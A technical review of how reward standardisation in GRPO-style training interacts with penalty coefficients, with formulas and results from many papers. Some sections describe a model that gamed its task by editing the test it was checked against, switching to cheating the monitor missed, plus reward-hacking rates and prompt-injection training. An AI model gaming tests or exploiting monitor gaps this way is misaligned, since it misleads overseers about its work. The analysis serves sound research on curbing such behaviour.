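A length penalty with a small coefficient can also have a large effect, though a proof of this effect overstates it. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study why models trained to reason briefly sometimes collapse into answers too short to be useful. They argue that the main cause is a length penalty on wrong answers.

The proof uses two wrong answers to the same prompt, with lengths ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ and rewards −βℓ₁ and −βℓ₂. The shorter answer's reward is β(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/2 above the mean, and the standard deviation is the same amount, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The coefficient β and the difference in length both cancel. If the longer answer has 5,000 tokens, the shorter one gets an advantage of +1 whether it has 4,999 tokens or 500.

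With two answers, the size of each advantage stays at 1 as the lengths converge, because each length's distance from the mean shrinks at the same rate as σ, as Lee and colleagues' own formula shows. They nevertheless claim that the advantages grow without limit because σ approaches zero. The appendix derives this by shrinking the spread of the lengths while keeping their difference fixed, which is impossible with two answers. Advantages are also limited in larger groups, and cannot exceed 3.87 in a group of 16.

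The proof does show that length pressure in an all-wrong group does not fade as answers become more alike. In practice, ε eventually weakens it, and the advantages do not explode. Lee and colleagues trained with TRL, whose default ε is 0.0001, and expressed length as a share of 8,192 tokens. With β = 0.01, ε would halve the advantages once the standard deviation of lengths in an all-wrong group fell to about 82 tokens.

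They trained Qwen3-1.7B with 16 responses per prompt. Every run in the comparison gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and the runs differed in β. The table gives accuracy and average answer length on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

| Setting | After 600 updates | After 1,200 updates |
|---|---|---|
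| β = 0, first run | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| β = 0, second run | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| β = 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| β = 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| β = 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

All three runs with a positive β collapsed, and the smallest β did not delay the collapse. This looks like the cancellation in the proof. But one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed, at about the same time as the run with β = 0.01. With only one run for each positive value, the table is weak evidence that the penalty on wrong answers caused the collapses.

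It is also unclear whether the runs used the right penalty. For a wrong answer, the printed reward formula subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length. This deduction shrinks as the answer gets longer, so it favours longer wrong answers, while the reward in the proof favours shorter ones. If the code matched the printed formula, the β term cannot have directly pushed wrong answers to become shorter. If the formula is a misprint, the runs at least test the right penalty.

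The bonus for short correct answers is another possible cause, since its weight also cancels in groups where every answer is correct. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, about 19% of its groups of 16 answers will be entirely correct. Lee and colleagues calculate that on a problem the model solves 20% of the time, only 2.8% of groups will be entirely wrong. They also attribute the collapse at β = 0 to the compression of correct answers, but their explanation again relies on the mistaken claim of divergence.

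One other run used a length penalty with the sign assumed in the proof. It subtracted 0.3 times the relative length from the reward for every answer, right or wrong. Accuracy fell to 68.0% and answers shrank to 561 tokens, but the effect of penalising right answers can't be separated from the effect of penalising wrong ones.

### A correct answer with a negative advantage

A penalty that is too strong can also make the update discourage correct answers. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses, three correct and three wrong. Without a length penalty, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 1. The penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The third, which is 4,000 tokens long, then has an advantage of −0.17.

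The change of sign comes from subtracting the mean. The six rewards average 0.255, so the third answer is 0.055 below the mean before any division. Dividing by σ only changes −0.055 to −0.17. The example uses the population standard deviation to get 1 but the sample standard deviation to get −0.17. With the population version throughout, the advantage would go from 1 to −0.18.

Li and colleagues note that other methods have similar problems, including RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the other responses. In this example, that average is 0.266, so the third answer scores 0.066 below it. Removing the division would therefore leave the advantage negative.

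The same test works for a fixed penalty. Suppose k of the G answers in a group are correct and one correct answer is flagged. Its advantage is negative if

λ > (G − k)/(G − 1)

In a group of eight with four correct answers, λ has to exceed 0.57 to give a correct answer with the behaviour a negative advantage. The threshold falls to 0.14 with seven correct answers, and with eight, any positive λ is enough. The developer may want a negative advantage if the behaviour is worse than a wrong answer. If the aim is only to favour correct answers without the behaviour over correct answers with it, the penalty is too strong for problems that the model nearly always solves.

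The standard deviation used to scale the rewards determines how strongly the update discourages the flagged answer. With λ = 0.2 and seven of eight answers correct, the flagged answer's advantage is only −0.15, because most of the variation in reward comes from the wrong answer. With all eight correct, the advantage is −2.65.

### Missed detections

Some failures look like a scaling problem but have another cause, most importantly a detector that misses part of the behaviour. If the detector does not flag a response, b is 0, so the penalty is 0 whatever the value of λ.

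Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given integers to reach a target, using each integer once. It returned its solution as code, along with a function to test it. It earned the full reward if the solution passed the returned test, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, which was replacing the test with one that always passed.

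With a penalty, the model stopped cheating in ways the monitor could detect. But in about 26% of responses it removed the check that each integer was used only once, and the monitor never flagged this. The researchers tried several penalties and describe the result as "qualitatively similar regardless of penalty size".

A run can be insensitive to the penalty's size either because λ cancels or because the remaining cheating isn't flagged, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Examining the responses helps tell them apart. When λ cancels, the update still pushes against flagged responses, often strongly. In the puzzle experiment, flagged responses disappeared while unflagged cheating continued. Changing the divisor would not have helped, because the remaining cheating carried no penalty to rescale.

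A larger λ can make up for random misses, like those of the simulated monitor in *Steering RL Training*. If the monitor catches nine in ten hacks of every kind, raising λ lowers the average reward for hacking. But a kind of hack that it never catches still earns its full reward, however large λ is.

### Behaviour that never appears

A penalty also has no effect on behaviour the model never produces during training. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses. At that rate, a batch of 256 responses contains no such responses about 79% of the time. A flag rate of zero in the first few updates is therefore not evidence of how strong the penalty is.

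If a behaviour is rare enough, the penalty can have no effect for a whole run. The model produces 51,200 responses over 200 updates, so a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would occur about 0.5 times on average, and a run could easily end without producing it. The final model might look as though the penalty had worked, but training with λ set to zero would have given the same result.

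A penalised run that never learns to hack might not have learned to without the penalty either, and only a comparison with unpenalised runs can rule this out. On the hardest set of problems used by Wong and colleagues, every unpenalised run learned to hack, so a penalised run that does not is good evidence that the penalty works. On the easiest set, 40% of unpenalised runs never learned to hack, so three out of three penalised runs would avoid hacking about 6% of the time even if the penalty did nothing.

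### Why easier problems reduced hacking

In the same study, the difficulty of the problems changed how often models hacked, which might seem to be an effect of standardisation. Wong and colleagues trained on three sets of equal size, on which the model's initial performance was 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a penalty, all of the runs on the hardest set learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 updates later on the easiest set. Extending the runs on that set from 400 to 800 updates made only minor differences. Runs with a penalty also hacked less on easier problems.

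Easier problems produce more groups in which every answer is correct, and a fixed penalty acts at full strength in those groups. But this cannot explain the result for the runs that had no penalty. Wong and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that easier problems give the model more reward for correct answers, which competes with the reward for hacking. A further experiment, which changed the spread of rewards by giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, did not produce clear results.

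Their explanation works without dividing by σ. A lone unpenalised hack among 15 wrong answers scores 2.81 above the group mean. If seven of the other answers are correct, it scores 1.50 above the mean. Dividing by σ makes this difference larger, giving advantages of 3.87 and 1.00, so it may have added to the effect. Every run used standardisation, so the experiment cannot show whether it did.

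## Standardising the task reward and the penalty separately

The correction that researchers have studied most gives the task reward and the penalty a divisor each. The algorithm centres the task reward and the flag, divides each by its own standard deviation within the group, and only then combines them:

A = Z_T − λ′Z_b

Here Z_T is (T − mean(T))/σ_T and Z_b is (b − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The new coefficient, λ′, is the weight of one standard deviation of the flag relative to one standard deviation of task reward, not an amount in points of task reward. At λ′ = 1 the two parts have equal weight.

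### What the new coefficient means

If two responses have the same task reward and only one carries a flag, their advantages now differ by

effective penalty = λ′/√(p(1 − p))

When the two are standardised separately, the effective penalty no longer depends on how much the task reward varies. The table compares the two methods in groups of eight, both with a penalty coefficient of 0.2. The last column gives the new effective penalty in points of task reward, calculated by multiplying it by σ_T.

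| Group of 8 | Effective penalty, total standardised, λ = 0.2 | Effective penalty, parts standardised separately, λ′ = 0.2 | Equivalent deduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, one correct response flagged | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 correct, one correct response flagged | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 correct, one flagged | 3.02 | 0.60 | no task variation to compare with |
| 4 correct, 4 flagged, no link between them | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

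When one answer is flagged, the effective penalty is 0.60 whether four, seven or all eight answers are correct. Halving λ′ halves the penalty even in the all-correct group, where λ previously cancelled out.

However, a flag no longer deducts a fixed number of points. It deducts 0.30 points in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Deducting exactly λ points would require setting λ′ to λ√(p(1 − p))/σ_T, which differs from group to group.

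A developer who switches methods therefore has to choose the coefficient again. The penalty of 3.0 in *Steering RL Training* equalled the reward for passing the tests. In a group of 16 where half the responses pass and one is flagged, λ′ = 3.0 would penalise the flagged response by the equivalent of 18.6 points, about six times the reward for passing.

Whether this loss matters depends on what the rewards represent. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train models to caption images in *BalCapRLa*, with separate scores for correctness, coverage and language. They prove that if the algorithm adds the rewards before standardising them, it cannot distinguish between two responses with the same total, and they treat this as a defect. But when a developer sets a penalty as a fixed number of points, two responses with the same total are meant to be equally good, so the developer wants the algorithm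 to treat them alike.

### When the update disfavours the behaviour

With these advantages, the push becomes

push = Cov(T, b)/σ_T − λ′√(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) · (ρ − λ′)

Here ρ is the correlation between the task reward and the flag, Cov(T, b)/(σ_T√(p(1 − p))). A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a λ′ above 1 gives a negative push in every group that contains both flagged and unflagged responses, whatever the scale of the task reward. If the task reward is constant, any positive λ′ is enough.

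In the earlier two-prompt example, ρ is 1 on prompt 1 and 0 on prompt 2. With λ′ = 0.6, the pushes are +0.20 and −0.30, so the behaviour becomes rarer overall. Any λ′ above 0.5 has this effect, whereas λ had to reach 1 when the algorithm standardised the total.

Standardising the two separately also removes the sudden jump in advantage for early hacks. A single caught hack among 15 wrong answers has an advantage of 3.87(1 − λ′), which falls steadily as λ′ rises instead of flipping from +3.87 to −3.87.

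Below 1, the sign of the push depends on correlation and no longer on the task gain δ. Consider two behaviours in groups of 16 with eight correct answers:

- One response shows the behaviour and is correct. δ is 0.53 and ρ is 0.26.
- Eight responses show the behaviour and six of them are correct. δ is 0.50 and ρ is 0.50.

A λ′ of 0.4 makes the rare behaviour less likely and the common one more likely, although they earn almost the same reward. Learned reward models can produce a more extreme case. If a flattering phrase adds 0.01 to the score of otherwise equal answers, ρ is 1, so λ′ must exceed 1 to discourage the phrase. Deducting 0.02 points directly from the score of answers that contain it would also be enough.

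The guarantee for λ′ > 1 covers only flagged responses. Consider the previous section's group of six wrong answers, nine caught hacks and one missed hack. At λ′ = 1, the missed hack has an advantage of +1.91, and the advantages of all ten hacks sum to +0.94. The sum turns negative only when λ′ exceeds 1.14.

### Rare flags and detector errors

The effective penalty depends on the flag rate, so it is large when flags are rare. If one response in a group of 16 is flagged, the penalty puts a gap of 4.13λ′ between it and the others. Standardising the penalty separately produces a gap this large in every group with a single flag. Standardising the total does so mainly in groups where the task reward hardly varies.

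Standardising the two separately magnifies the detector's mistakes. If a group of 16 has eight correct answers and the detector wrongly flags one of them, then at λ′ = 1 the flagged answer's advantage is −2.87, while an unflagged wrong answer's is −0.74. The false flag lowers the correct answer's advantage by 2.07 times as much as being wrong would.

The magnification is greatest when flags are least reliable. Once the behaviour has vanished, every flag is false. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses will still flag something in about 15% of groups of 16, and most of those flags will be the only one in their group. A λ′ well below 1 limits the damage but no longer guarantees a negative push.

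### Four published versions

*The Overthinker's DIET* uses a version called Advantage Weighting, which standardises the outcome and the length penalty separately and then multiplies the standardised penalty by a weight. This weight corresponds to λ′ and can rise with the share of correct answers to the prompt.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) standardise each reward and add the results without weights, which fixes λ′ at 1. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are very large, each of the K rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. They also show that rescaling a reward doesn't change how the method ranks responses, which is useful when the rewards come from models with arbitrary scales. A fixed penalty therefore has the same effect whether it deducts 0.2 or 20. They acknowledge that equal weights can be unsuitable when priorities differ,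 as with safety and style, and leave weighted versions to future work.

With any of these methods, the coefficient λ controls the penalty's strength only if it multiplies the flag after standardisation. If the reward function itself returns −λ for a flagged response, the penalty's standard deviation is proportional to λ, so dividing by it cancels λ.

*GDPO* standardises each reward separately, then multiplies it by its weight. The final batch step divides every advantage by the same number, so it doesn't change the signs of the pushes. But it can make λ′ cancel again. If the task reward doesn't vary within any group, the batch's standard deviation is λ′ times the square root of the share of groups in which the flag varies, so the advantages are the same for any positive λ′. Leaving out the batch step would not help much, since Adam also removes most of a common factor. In *GDPO*'s tests,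 some runs without the step failed to converge.

Hu and colleagues show that their correlation-based divisor can replace the one in this last step. The replacement multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor. They claim that their divisor is compatible with GDPO, not that it improves on GDPO in general.

In Constrained GRPO, Girgis and colleagues combine the standardised parts with weights that add up to 1, which the algorithm can adjust during training. Here λ′ corresponds to the penalty's weight divided by the task reward's weight.

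If a part does not vary within the group, its standard deviation is zero and the formula gives 0/0, so all four versions need a rule for this case. Adding ε to each divisor, as *The Overthinker's DIET* does, makes the standardised value zero. The printed group formulas in *GDPO* and *MO-GRPO* contain no ε, so a developer who copies them has to add one.

Small variations in the task reward are harder to handle. If a reward model's scores for eight equally good answers differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by σ_T gives this noise the same spread as a real difference between right and wrong answers. An ε of 0.0001 barely reduces this amplification. Setting a minimum value for σ_T would reduce it more, but that minimum is another number to choose.

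### Tool calling and the run without division

*GDPO* argues for standardising each reward separately because this produces more distinct advantages. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, standardising the total gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2. Separate standardisation makes the advantages twice as large for the second pair. However, more distinct advantages do not necessarily make a better update. One of the paper's examples is also mistaken. Across three responses, one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and the paper claims that the separately standardised advantages do not vanish, but they cancel exactly when the rewards have equal weights.

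The experiments are more informative. One trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external software tools, using 4,000 examples, four responses per prompt and 100 updates. Each response received a correctness score from −3 to 3, plus 1 point if it was correctly formatted. After centring, this bonus is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1 for bad formatting. The table gives averages over five runs on a standard test of tool calling.

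| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO on the total | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO on the total | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's gains are modest, and they are smaller for the 3B model. Without division, the average is 0%, so all five runs failed to learn the format, although the model used it in nearly 5% of responses before training.

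*GDPO* attributes this failure to unstable training. It may instead have happened because removing the division reduces the influence of groups with similar correctness scores, where the format reward has the most effect. A one-point difference in format reward then competes with correctness differences of several points in other groups. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### A length limit as a fixed penalty

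A second experiment in *GDPO* used a reward with the same structure as a fixed penalty. A correct answer to a maths problem earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another point. Training ran for 500 updates with 16 responses per prompt. The results below are for AIME, a difficult maths competition. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of answers over the 4,000-token limit.

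| Model | Before training | GRPO on the total | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for all three models and kept more answers within the limit, but it did not raise any model's accuracy above its starting point. The two methods were often within a point of each other on easier test sets.

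Changing the length reward's weight had less effect than one might expect from the formula for the effective penalty. For the 7B model, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 moved GDPO's share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. The push formula may explain why. If long answers are only weakly correlated with correct ones, ρ is below the three larger weights, and the update keeps discouraging long answers until few are left. λ′ then affects how fast they disappear but not how many remain.

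The weight became more useful once only correct answers could earn the length point. Lowering it then steadily raised the share of long answers. With this reward at full weight, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 53.3% and 29.2% for GRPO.

*The Overthinker's DIET* tested graded length penalties on a 1.5B model, with eight responses per prompt. It compared Advantage Weighting with subtracting the same penalties before standardisation. At similar answer lengths, accuracy was higher with Advantage Weighting for every penalty setting shown. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the results appear only as curves, and the full DIET method without Advantage Weighting performed so badly that the plot omits it.

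In a preliminary test of one DIET variant, changing the penalty coefficient changed both answer length and accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average answer from 5,988 to 3,349 tokens and lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 47.4%. At 1.0, answers averaged 2,194 tokens and accuracy fell to 39.2%.

### Driving and school arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues, whose gridworld results also favoured separate standardisation, tested it on the driving benchmark NAVSIM. They trained a 3B vision-language model to plan a car's path, with 16 plans per scene. The rewards covered collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a combination of progress and comfort. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the plan breaks a safety rule that the human driver kept. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a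 disturbed position.

| Reward weights | Total standardised, stages 1 and 2 | Parts standardised separately, stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 0.445, 0.347 | 0.490, 0.370 |
| Tuned and fixed | 0.463, 0.350 | 0.623, 0.385 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.743, 0.436 | 0.774, 0.516 |

Separate standardisation did better in every row, with the largest gain for tuned fixed weights. But all four runs with fixed weights left the model worse than before this training, when it scored 0.651 and 0.444. Adjusting the weights during training mattered more than the choice of standardisation.

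The tuned weights gave 0.8 to staying on the drivable area and only 0.05 to progress and comfort. But when the algorithm standardised the total, progress rose from 0.836 to 0.967, while compliance with the drivable area fell from 0.789 to 0.643. Cancellation would produce this pattern, because if all 16 plans in a group obey the safety rules, only progress and comfort vary, and standardising the total removes their weight of 0.05. When the algorithm standardised the terms separately, the weight remained, and compliance fell only to 0.765. Girgis and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards terms with high variance.

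The runs with adjustable weights also fit this explanation. When the algorithm standardised the total, it raised the weight on the drivable area almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target and progress kept rising. Raising the weight on one reward cannot weaken a second reward in a group where only the second varies. When the algorithm standardised the rewards separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 updates.

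On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Girgis and colleagues gave the main reward for short answers. They set minimum rates for correct answers, correct format and whole-number results, and the algorithm adjusted the weights to meet them. Separate standardisation raised the share of correct answers from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5B model, from 75.1% to 80.2% for a 3B model and from 73.1% to 88.7% for a 7B model.

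The 7B model's answers averaged 120 tokens when the algorithm standardised the total and 257 when it standardised the parts separately. In groups where every answer is correct, standardising the total applies the length reward at full strength, which may have made the answers too short. GDPO scored 62.9%, 77.0% and 76.8% with the three models. Comparing GDPO with Constrained GRPO is less direct, because Constrained GRPO also enforces minimum rates.

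### When the problem is scale

Some gains from separate standardisation come from correcting an imbalance that dividing by σ did not cause. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate from English, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied much more than the accuracy score. With GRPO on the total, Llama-3.2-3B learned to raise its readability score by not translating, and 68.7% of its outputs in a Chinese task were not in Chinese. MO-GRPO, which standardises each score separately, reduced this to 5.6%, below the 14.7% before training. The division did not cause this failure, since GRPO without it reached 70.7%.

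The researchers then gave every non-Chinese output a readability score of 10. Lower scores are better, and the untrained model's translations averaged about −2.4. The share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO, with or without division, and to 0.6% with MO-GRPO, so a large enough penalty removed almost all of the difference between the methods. Because this penalty was part of the readability score, MO-GRPO did not standardise it separately.

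Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured on an older dataset. The model again did not exploit the readability score, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They warn that these statistics differ between datasets, which can make training unstable.

Equal weights can also stop the model from learning. In a test of general instructions, one reward model gave higher scores to long answers, while a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. With MO-GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B's scores hardly changed, going from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first reward and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals. With a fixed penalty it would be a problem, because when ρ is close to 1 and λ′ is 1, the two parts nearly cancel and the model learns little from either.

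### DVAO and the return to points

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, keep the separate parts but weight each one by its own standard deviation, then divide by the sum of the weights. Multiplying a part by its standard deviation undoes the earlier division, so for a fixed penalty the formula becomes

A = [(T − mean(T)) − λ(b − p)] / [σ_T + λ√(p(1 − p))]

The numerator is the same as when GRPO standardises the total, so λ is still a deduction in points and the sign of the push still depends on δ − λ. λ also cancels again when the task reward is constant.

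DVAO introduces a divisor that does not shrink when the penalty offsets the task reward. On prompt 1 of the two-prompt example, with λ = 0.6, the divisor is 0.8 instead of 0.2, so the push is +0.13 instead of +0.50. On prompt 2 the push is −0.19, so the behaviour becomes rarer overall, as it does without division.

Jiang and colleagues compared four methods with equal weights, on maths with a length limit and on tool calling with a required format. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the share of responses that met the length or format requirement.

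| Task and model | Total standardised | Parts standardised separately | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.0%, 96.4% | 38.8%, 96.2% | 13.4%, 97.8% | 42.2%, 99.9% |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.3%, 98.7% | 45.4%, 98.8% | 14.7%, 100.0% | 47.5%, 99.9% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.0%, 60.5% | 53.5%, 64.7% | 52.7%, 65.9% | 56.7%, 76.7% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.4%, 76.4% | 44.3%, 68.0% | 60.1%, 68.1% | 63.0%, 79.2% |

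These results weaken the case for separate standardisation. On maths, it was no better than standardising the total. On tool calling, it was better with the smaller model but much worse with the larger one. GDPO's accuracy on maths fell below that of the untrained models, which scored 25.8% and 33.3%. The maths runs in *GDPO* show no such collapse. In principle, GDPO differs from plain separate standardisation only by one factor per batch, so the formulas do not explain a drop from 38.8% to 13.4%. Differences in training settings may be responsible.

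DVAO had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons, exceeding that of standardising the total by 1 to 6 percentage points. With equal weights, both methods trade off accuracy against the extra requirement in the same way within a group. DVAO's higher accuracy must therefore come from its divisor, which makes the advantages smaller in groups where the two rewards conflict.

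## Changing the divisor or the penalty coefficient

Other corrections change only the divisor, or only how the penalty enters the advantage. Removing the division is the most direct way to restore control over the penalty, but the division also helps many models learn the task.

### Why trainers divide

Ge and colleagues treat 1/σ as a step size suited to each prompt's curvature. They also explain why the divisor should be σ rather than the variance σ². Their curvature bound is proportional to σ² only at the model's current weights. Over the length of a full step it is proportional to σ, so a step proportional to 1/σ is still safe. Their proof gives a better guarantee with division by σ than without it when the average σ is below 0.4, but it compares upper bounds rather than actual speeds.

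In their experiments, the benefit depended on the prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K. By update 300, dividing by each group's σ gave higher training accuracy than not dividing, by about 3 points on easier problems and about 7 points on harder ones. A 7B model showed the same ordering on a hard training set. On a set that this model had largely solved, the final differences between group division, batch division and no division were within the normal variation between seeds.

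The step-size argument doesn't justify the division's effect on a penalty. Multiplying a prompt's whole reward by λ multiplies both its gradient and its curvature by λ, so a step adapted to the curvature cancels λ. This cancellation is harmless if each prompt is a separate problem, but a developer usually sets λ to limit a behaviour across all prompts.

Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples each prompt with probability proportional to its σ. On average, the sampling cancels the 1/σ weight, so the expected update points in the same direction as with no division. In principle, this also restores the intended balance between penalty and task, provided the program estimates σ from the total reward. They tested it only with right-or-wrong rewards. With a rare flag, the running estimate of σ for a solved prompt would often be zero, so the program would seldom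 sample that prompt.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can amplify noise when the rewards are dense, meaning that they take many closely spaced values. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave out the division for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, where they multiply a reward model's score by a measure of how much a response differs from the others. Their main comparison with GRPO also changes the reward, so it doesn't measure the effect of the divisor alone.

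Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with right-or-wrong rewards in *Part I*, a comparison of common training techniques. When they trained Qwen3 base models on easy maths problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform and the standard deviation fell. Removing the divisor made training on these problems more stable and effective, but made little difference on hard ones. They removed it from a version that standardised over the batch, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage Ge and colleagues found for group division.

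### No division, or division by a constant

Dr. GRPO uses the centred reward as the advantage:

A = (T − mean(T)) − λ(b − p)

Without division by the standard deviation, the effective penalty is λ in every group, and a correct answer is always worth 1. Solved prompts therefore lose most of their influence on the behaviour. In the all-correct group of eight with one flag and λ = 0.2, the push shrinks from −0.33 to −0.02. This is the main drawback if the developer wants to remove a behaviour that appears mostly on easy prompts. Differences in small reward terms also become harder to learn from, which may explain why the models never learned the required format in *GDPO*'s run without division.

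*Plan-R1*, the driving planner, divides the centred reward by a constant c, so a fixed deduction of λ would have an effective penalty of λ/c. As with a batch divisor, c matters little under Adam, except that it changes the relative weight of the KL term.

Tang and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on nuPlan, a driving simulation benchmark. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Training | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score when other cars react |
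|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 85.61 | 94.83 | 91.64 | 82.81 |
| GRPO | 88.65 | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.35 |
| Constant divisor | 91.23 | 97.32 | 91.94 | 90.04 |

GRPO training made collision avoidance slightly worse, even though a collision reduced the whole reward to zero. With a constant divisor, collision avoidance improved, but the planner lost most of GRPO's gain in progress. The share of groups containing a safety violation fell from 6.7% to 4.7% during training.

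Here, removing σ strengthened the penalty because violations caused most of the variation in the groups where they occurred. In a group of correct answers with one flag, however, removing σ weakens the penalty. A developer should therefore check which kind of group contains most of the flags before removing σ.

### One divisor for the batch

Dividing by a batch standard deviation σ_B, calculated after subtracting each group's mean, gives an effective penalty of λ/σ_B in every group. The ratio of the penalty to the reward for a correct answer is the same as without division, but the overall scale varies with the batch's rewards. If task reward varies within none of the groups, σ_B is proportional to λ, and λ cancels for the whole batch.

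The evidence conflicts on which divisor gives better task performance. *Part I* found that, after subtracting the group mean, dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group standard deviation for both 4B and 8B base models. Ge and colleagues found the reverse with their 1.5B model. The studies used different models and data, and neither included a penalty.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a batch divisor with a length limit in *DLER*. Any response over the limit scored 0, even if it was correct. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with 16 responses per prompt and tested it on AIME. In a comparison of two runs, accuracy under group division kept falling as answers became shorter. With the batch divisor, accuracy began to recover after about 100 updates and ended about 3% higher at a similar length.

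The limit in *DLER* leaves every reward at 0 or 1, so σ is at least 0.24 in any group of 16 whose rewards are not all the same. Dividing by the group's σ therefore cannot magnify this penalty as much as it magnifies a deduction of 0.02. The gain must come from something else, such as the different weighting of easy and hard prompts.

### A floor under the divisor

A smaller change is to keep the group's σ but set a minimum value for it. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) divides by σ or by a floor that grows with the average size of the returns, whichever is larger. None of the paper's ablations removed the floor.

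With right-or-wrong rewards, a natural floor is the smallest σ that a group with both right and wrong answers can have without a penalty, which is √(G − 1)/G, or 0.33 for groups of eight. At λ = 0.2, this floor reduces the effective penalty in the all-correct group from 3.02 to 0.60, and halving λ then halves the effective penalty. Mixed groups hardly change. But the floor corrects only the most extreme weights, and in the earlier two-prompt example the behaviour would still grow slightly.

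### CorrGRPO

Hu and colleagues keep the centred total reward but replace the covariances in the divisor with correlations. For a fixed penalty this gives

A = [(T − mean(T)) − λ(b − p)] / (√(2 − 2ρ) + ε)

where ρ is the correlation between task reward and flag. The effective penalty is about λ/√(2 − 2ρ), which does not depend on how much the task reward varies. If the task reward or the flag is constant, the method leaves it out of the sum and the divisor is 1. The all-correct group with one flag therefore has an effective penalty of λ.

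The formula has a weakness when the behaviour is the only way to earn the task reward, because ρ is then 1 and the divisor is just ε. This matters for reward hacking, where the first caught hack may appear in a group with 15 wrong answers. If passing the tests is worth 3.0, λ is 1.5 and ε is 0.0001, that hack gets a positive advantage in the thousands despite the penalty. A program that uses this formula therefore needs a minimum value for the divisor.

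Hu and colleagues' agent-security experiment avoids this problem. An agent earned 1 point for completing the user's task and another if an attack hidden in a tool's output failed. After centring, the second reward is the same as a fixed penalty of 1 for a successful attack. When the two rewards are perfectly opposed, every response scores 1 in total, so the numerator is zero as well.

They trained three models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for such attacks, and also tested them on InjecAgent, a separate attack benchmark. Each cell shows the GRPO result first, then the CorrGRPO result.

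| Model | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00%, 1.54% | 66.92%, 84.36% | 8.80%, 5.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26%, 1.28% | 80.00%, 83.08% | 13.53%, 6.17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.05%, 1.54% | 77.18%, 75.13% | 13.94%, 7.98% |

On AgentDojo, which had only 390 attacked cases, two of the three models became slightly easier to attack: attacks succeeded in six and four more cases. On InjecAgent, all three models became harder to attack.

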